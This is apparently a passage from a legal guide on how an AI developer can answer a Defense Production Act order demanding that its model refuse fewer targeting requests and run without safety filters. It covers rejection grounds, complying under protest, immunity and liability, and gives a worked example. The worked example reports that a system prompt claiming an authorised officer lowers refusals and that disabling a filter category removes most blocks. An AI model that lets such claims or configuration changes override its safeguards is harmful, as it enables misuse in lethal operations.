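A company that rejects an order on time, in good faith and on a ground the regulation lists has not obviously disobeyed anything, even if a court later disagrees with its reading. Its position is worse after a warning, because under § 700.73 of the Code of Federal Regulations, Commerce can notify a company of an inadvertent failure and say how to correct it, and may then treat not correcting it as wilful. A developer that receives such a notice about a model's refusals should answer with test results and a plan.

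The government can also ask a court for an injunction to stop a violation or enforce compliance. This is the greater threat to a rich company, because a judge can impose daily fines on a party that defies an injunction until it obeys. But the government would first have to defend its reading of the Act before a judge. Courts are also traditionally reluctant to order skilled creative work, partly because they cannot easily supervise it. That reluctance would help a developer more against an order to retrain a model than against an order to switch off a filter.

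### Comply under protest and go to court

Charlie Bullock suggests, according to Rozenshtein, that a company resisting a formal order would most likely comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately seek a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days.

This is sound advice for a company with no grounds left for rejecting an order, but it should not be the first response to an ordinary rated order. A company that can reject a demand under § 700.13 does not need to comply with it to stay within the law. Bullock's approach becomes important if Commerce overrides the rejection or issues an allocation order.

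A protest must not make the acceptance conditional. "We will perform, and we reserve the right to challenge the directive" is an acceptance under protest, but "We will perform if a court upholds the directive" is not an acceptance.

To get a restraining order, the company must ordinarily show that it is likely to win, that it will suffer irreparable harm without one, and that fairness and the public interest favour it. The government would argue that a company already complying can wait for a final judgment. That argument is reasonable if the company has only signed a contract without a use limit, because a court could restore the limit later, although it could not undo a strike carried out in the meantime. The argument is much weaker if the company must retrain its model, because a judge cannot return the engineers' time and courts generally treat even a short loss of free speech rights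 as irreparable.

The government might also argue that the company must finish its appeal within Commerce, because the appeal decision is "the final administrative action" under § 700.81. The company can cite *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), in which the Supreme Court held that a party suing under the Administrative Procedure Act need not exhaust an agency appeal unless a statute requires it, or the agency's rules require it and suspend the decision during the appeal. Under Commerce's rules, a company "may" appeal and must comply in the meantime, so the company has a strong argument for going straight to court.

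### Immunity, and who pays for harm

Section 4557 protects a person from damages or penalties for acts or failures to act that result "directly or indirectly" from complying with a rule, regulation or order under the Act. The protection survives even if a court later holds the order invalid, so a developer that plans to challenge an order has a strong reason to comply with it under protest. Section 700.90 of the Code of Federal Regulations repeats the protection for official actions by Commerce.

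The immunity applies most clearly when customers sue because the company delayed or displaced their orders. Harm caused by an altered model is a harder case. Suppose a developer retrains its model under a directive, the model misidentifies a hospital as a barracks, and people die in the strike that follows. If their families sue in an American court, the developer will say that the deaths resulted at least indirectly from its compliance. The families can reply that the directive only required fewer refusals, and that the developer's careless choice of training examples caused the error. Their argument is stronger if the directive left more of the retraining decisions to the developer.

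They might also argue that a developer that accepted a demand it could have rejected did so by choice and was not complying with anything. The text does not clearly exclude voluntary acceptance, but a written direction from Commerce would make the immunity more secure. A foreign court might disregard the American statute altogether.

The developer has another possible defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A military contractor can escape liability under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government did not. A maximum refusal rate is unlikely to count as a reasonably precise specification. The warning requirement is easier to meet, and the reply to the order is a good place to give the warning. A lawyer should check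 how later rulings, including *Hencely v. Fluor*, have treated the defence.

If these defences fail, the developer will probably bear the loss. Hercules paid about $18.8 million and Thompson about $3.1 million, plus legal costs, to settle the Agent Orange claims, and in 1996 the Supreme Court refused them reimbursement. Thompson argued that the Act's protection implied a promise to repay suppliers, but the Court held that the provision gives "immunity, not indemnity", meaning that Congress had given suppliers a defence against liability but had not promised to pay if that defence failed.

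The companies also argued that the government had guaranteed the formula by prescribing it. The Court accepted that a buyer who supplies specifications impliedly warrants that a contractor can perform satisfactorily by following them, but it held that this warranty did not extend to third-party claims after performance. The same limit would apply to a developer that followed a military specification for training a model, and a developer that had designed the training itself would have a weaker case.

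A developer that wants reimbursement therefore needs an express promise. Most officials cannot give an unlimited one, because the Anti-Deficiency Act bars them from committing money that Congress has not appropriated. Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute, lets certain agencies indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks. The developer should request this protection before accepting a rated order, but cannot make acceptance conditional on getting it. People harmed abroad may be unable to recover damages from anyone, since the United States has not consented to ordinary damages suits over injuries in foreign countries or from wartime combat.

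### A worked order

This example assumes that Congress has extended the Act. On Monday 11 January 2027, an Army office sends a developer a signed order rated DO-C9, the Defense Department's symbol for miscellaneous programmes. Line 1 is hosted access to Version 4 of the developer's model from 1 March to 31 August, "for all lawful uses" and "without any safety filter". Line 2 is further training, due by 1 March, so that the model declines at most 5 per cent of lawful targeting requests.

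The fifteen working days end on 1 February if the company counts Martin Luther King Jr. Day as a working day, and on 2 February if it does not. Section 700.13 does not define the term, so the company should use the earlier date. It saves a copy of Version 4 and its settings on the day the order arrives, sends its questions to the contracting officer on 14 January, and replies to the order on 29 January.

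**Use limits.** The company's standard contract bans autonomous targeting. Its reply could read:

> Under § 700.13(c)(1), we reject line 1 as written because it omits our regular ban on autonomous targeting. We offer to accept line 1 with that ban, starting on 1 March as you asked.

The company should attach dated copies of its usage policy, a list showing that every contract for Version 4 contains the ban, and records of its refusals to waive the ban. The Army will probably argue that a usage policy is not a term of sale, point to any exception it can find, and ask Commerce to direct the company to accept the order. If the company has waived the ban for a similar customer, it should disclose the waiver and offer the Army the same terms.

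**The safety filter.** Three defence contractors already use Version 4 with the filter's weapons category off, on condition that they keep logs and limit access to trained staff. No customer has the whole filter off. The company could write:

> We will supply the configuration we supply to comparable customers, with the weapons category turned off, on the same conditions. Under § 700.13(c)(1), we reject removal of the remaining categories because those categories are a regular term for every customer.

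The company should attach the configuration records, the contractors' conditions with their names removed, and its own test results. Of 500 targeting prompts, the filter blocks 190 with the weapons category on and 5 with it off. The Army may well accept this offer, because the remaining categories barely affect the work it described. If the Army also has a laboratory that studies nerve agents, it will ask the company to turn off another category, and the company should ask for details of that work before answering.

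**Further training.** The company has never trained a model to a customer's order. Its reply could read:

> We reject line 2 under § 700.13(c)(2), because we do not perform this service for any customer. We also object that the First Amendment bars compelled training. We offer the Army a test of Version 4 with its own system prompt before 1 March.

The attachments should include the company's list of services, its refusals of similar requests, and an engineer's signed statement on how much training and retesting the work would need. They should also include the test results and a warning about known risks, such as the loss of refusals on unrelated subjects. Version 4 declines 356 (72 per cent) of the 495 prompts that get past the reduced filter, or 287 (58 per cent) with a system prompt identifying the user as an authorised officer. With that system prompt, the Army would get answers to 208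 of its 500 prompts without any training, but the refusal rate would still be far above the Army's limit of 5 per cent.

The Army will probably answer that the company has the staff and data to do the work, and that the Act defines services to include development. The Army may ask for records of any earlier custom variant. It could also buy from another developer, which would be quicker than a lawsuit.

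Suppose the Army goes to Commerce instead. On Tuesday 16 February, Commerce directs the company to supply line 1 without the ban and to finish the training by 30 April. The company writes the next day that it will comply under protest. On 18 February it asks Commerce for an adjustment and interim relief, and on 19 February it asks a court to restrain the training requirement, the part of the directive it has the strongest case against.

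Commerce has until 25 March to respond to the request. If the company receives a denial that day, the 45 days for an appeal end on Sunday 9 May, so the appeal should reach Commerce by Friday 7 May. But the retrained model is due on 30 April, so without interim relief or a court order, the company would have to finish the training before the appeal period ends.

### Mistakes in the company's records

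Inconsistent documents can damage a good reply. If the reply describes a refusal as a characteristic of the model, but the company writes on its website that it "enforces its usage policy through training", the government will quote the website. Lawyers may argue in the alternative about whether a use limit is a term or part of the product, but the reply, contract, model card, website and any sworn declaration should agree on what training the company did, why, and what the contract requires.

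A promise that no test supports is just as dangerous. A sales manager who wants the contract may write that the company "expects" refusals to fall below 5 per cent, and the Army may treat that as a commitment. The company should report what it measured and name the model version and settings it tested. It should be equally careful when claiming that something is impossible, because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime under 18 U.S.C. § 1001.

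An unrecorded change to the model's refusals after the order arrives can look like evasion. If the developer in the worked order had already planned to release Version 4.1 to all its customers on 25 January, it can go ahead, but it should keep the dated plan, run the same prompts on both versions and tell the Army about any difference. Section 700.91 requires accurate and complete records of a rated transaction to be kept for at least three years. A developer should keep the old weights at least that long, because a written description cannot show how the model would have answered a particular request.
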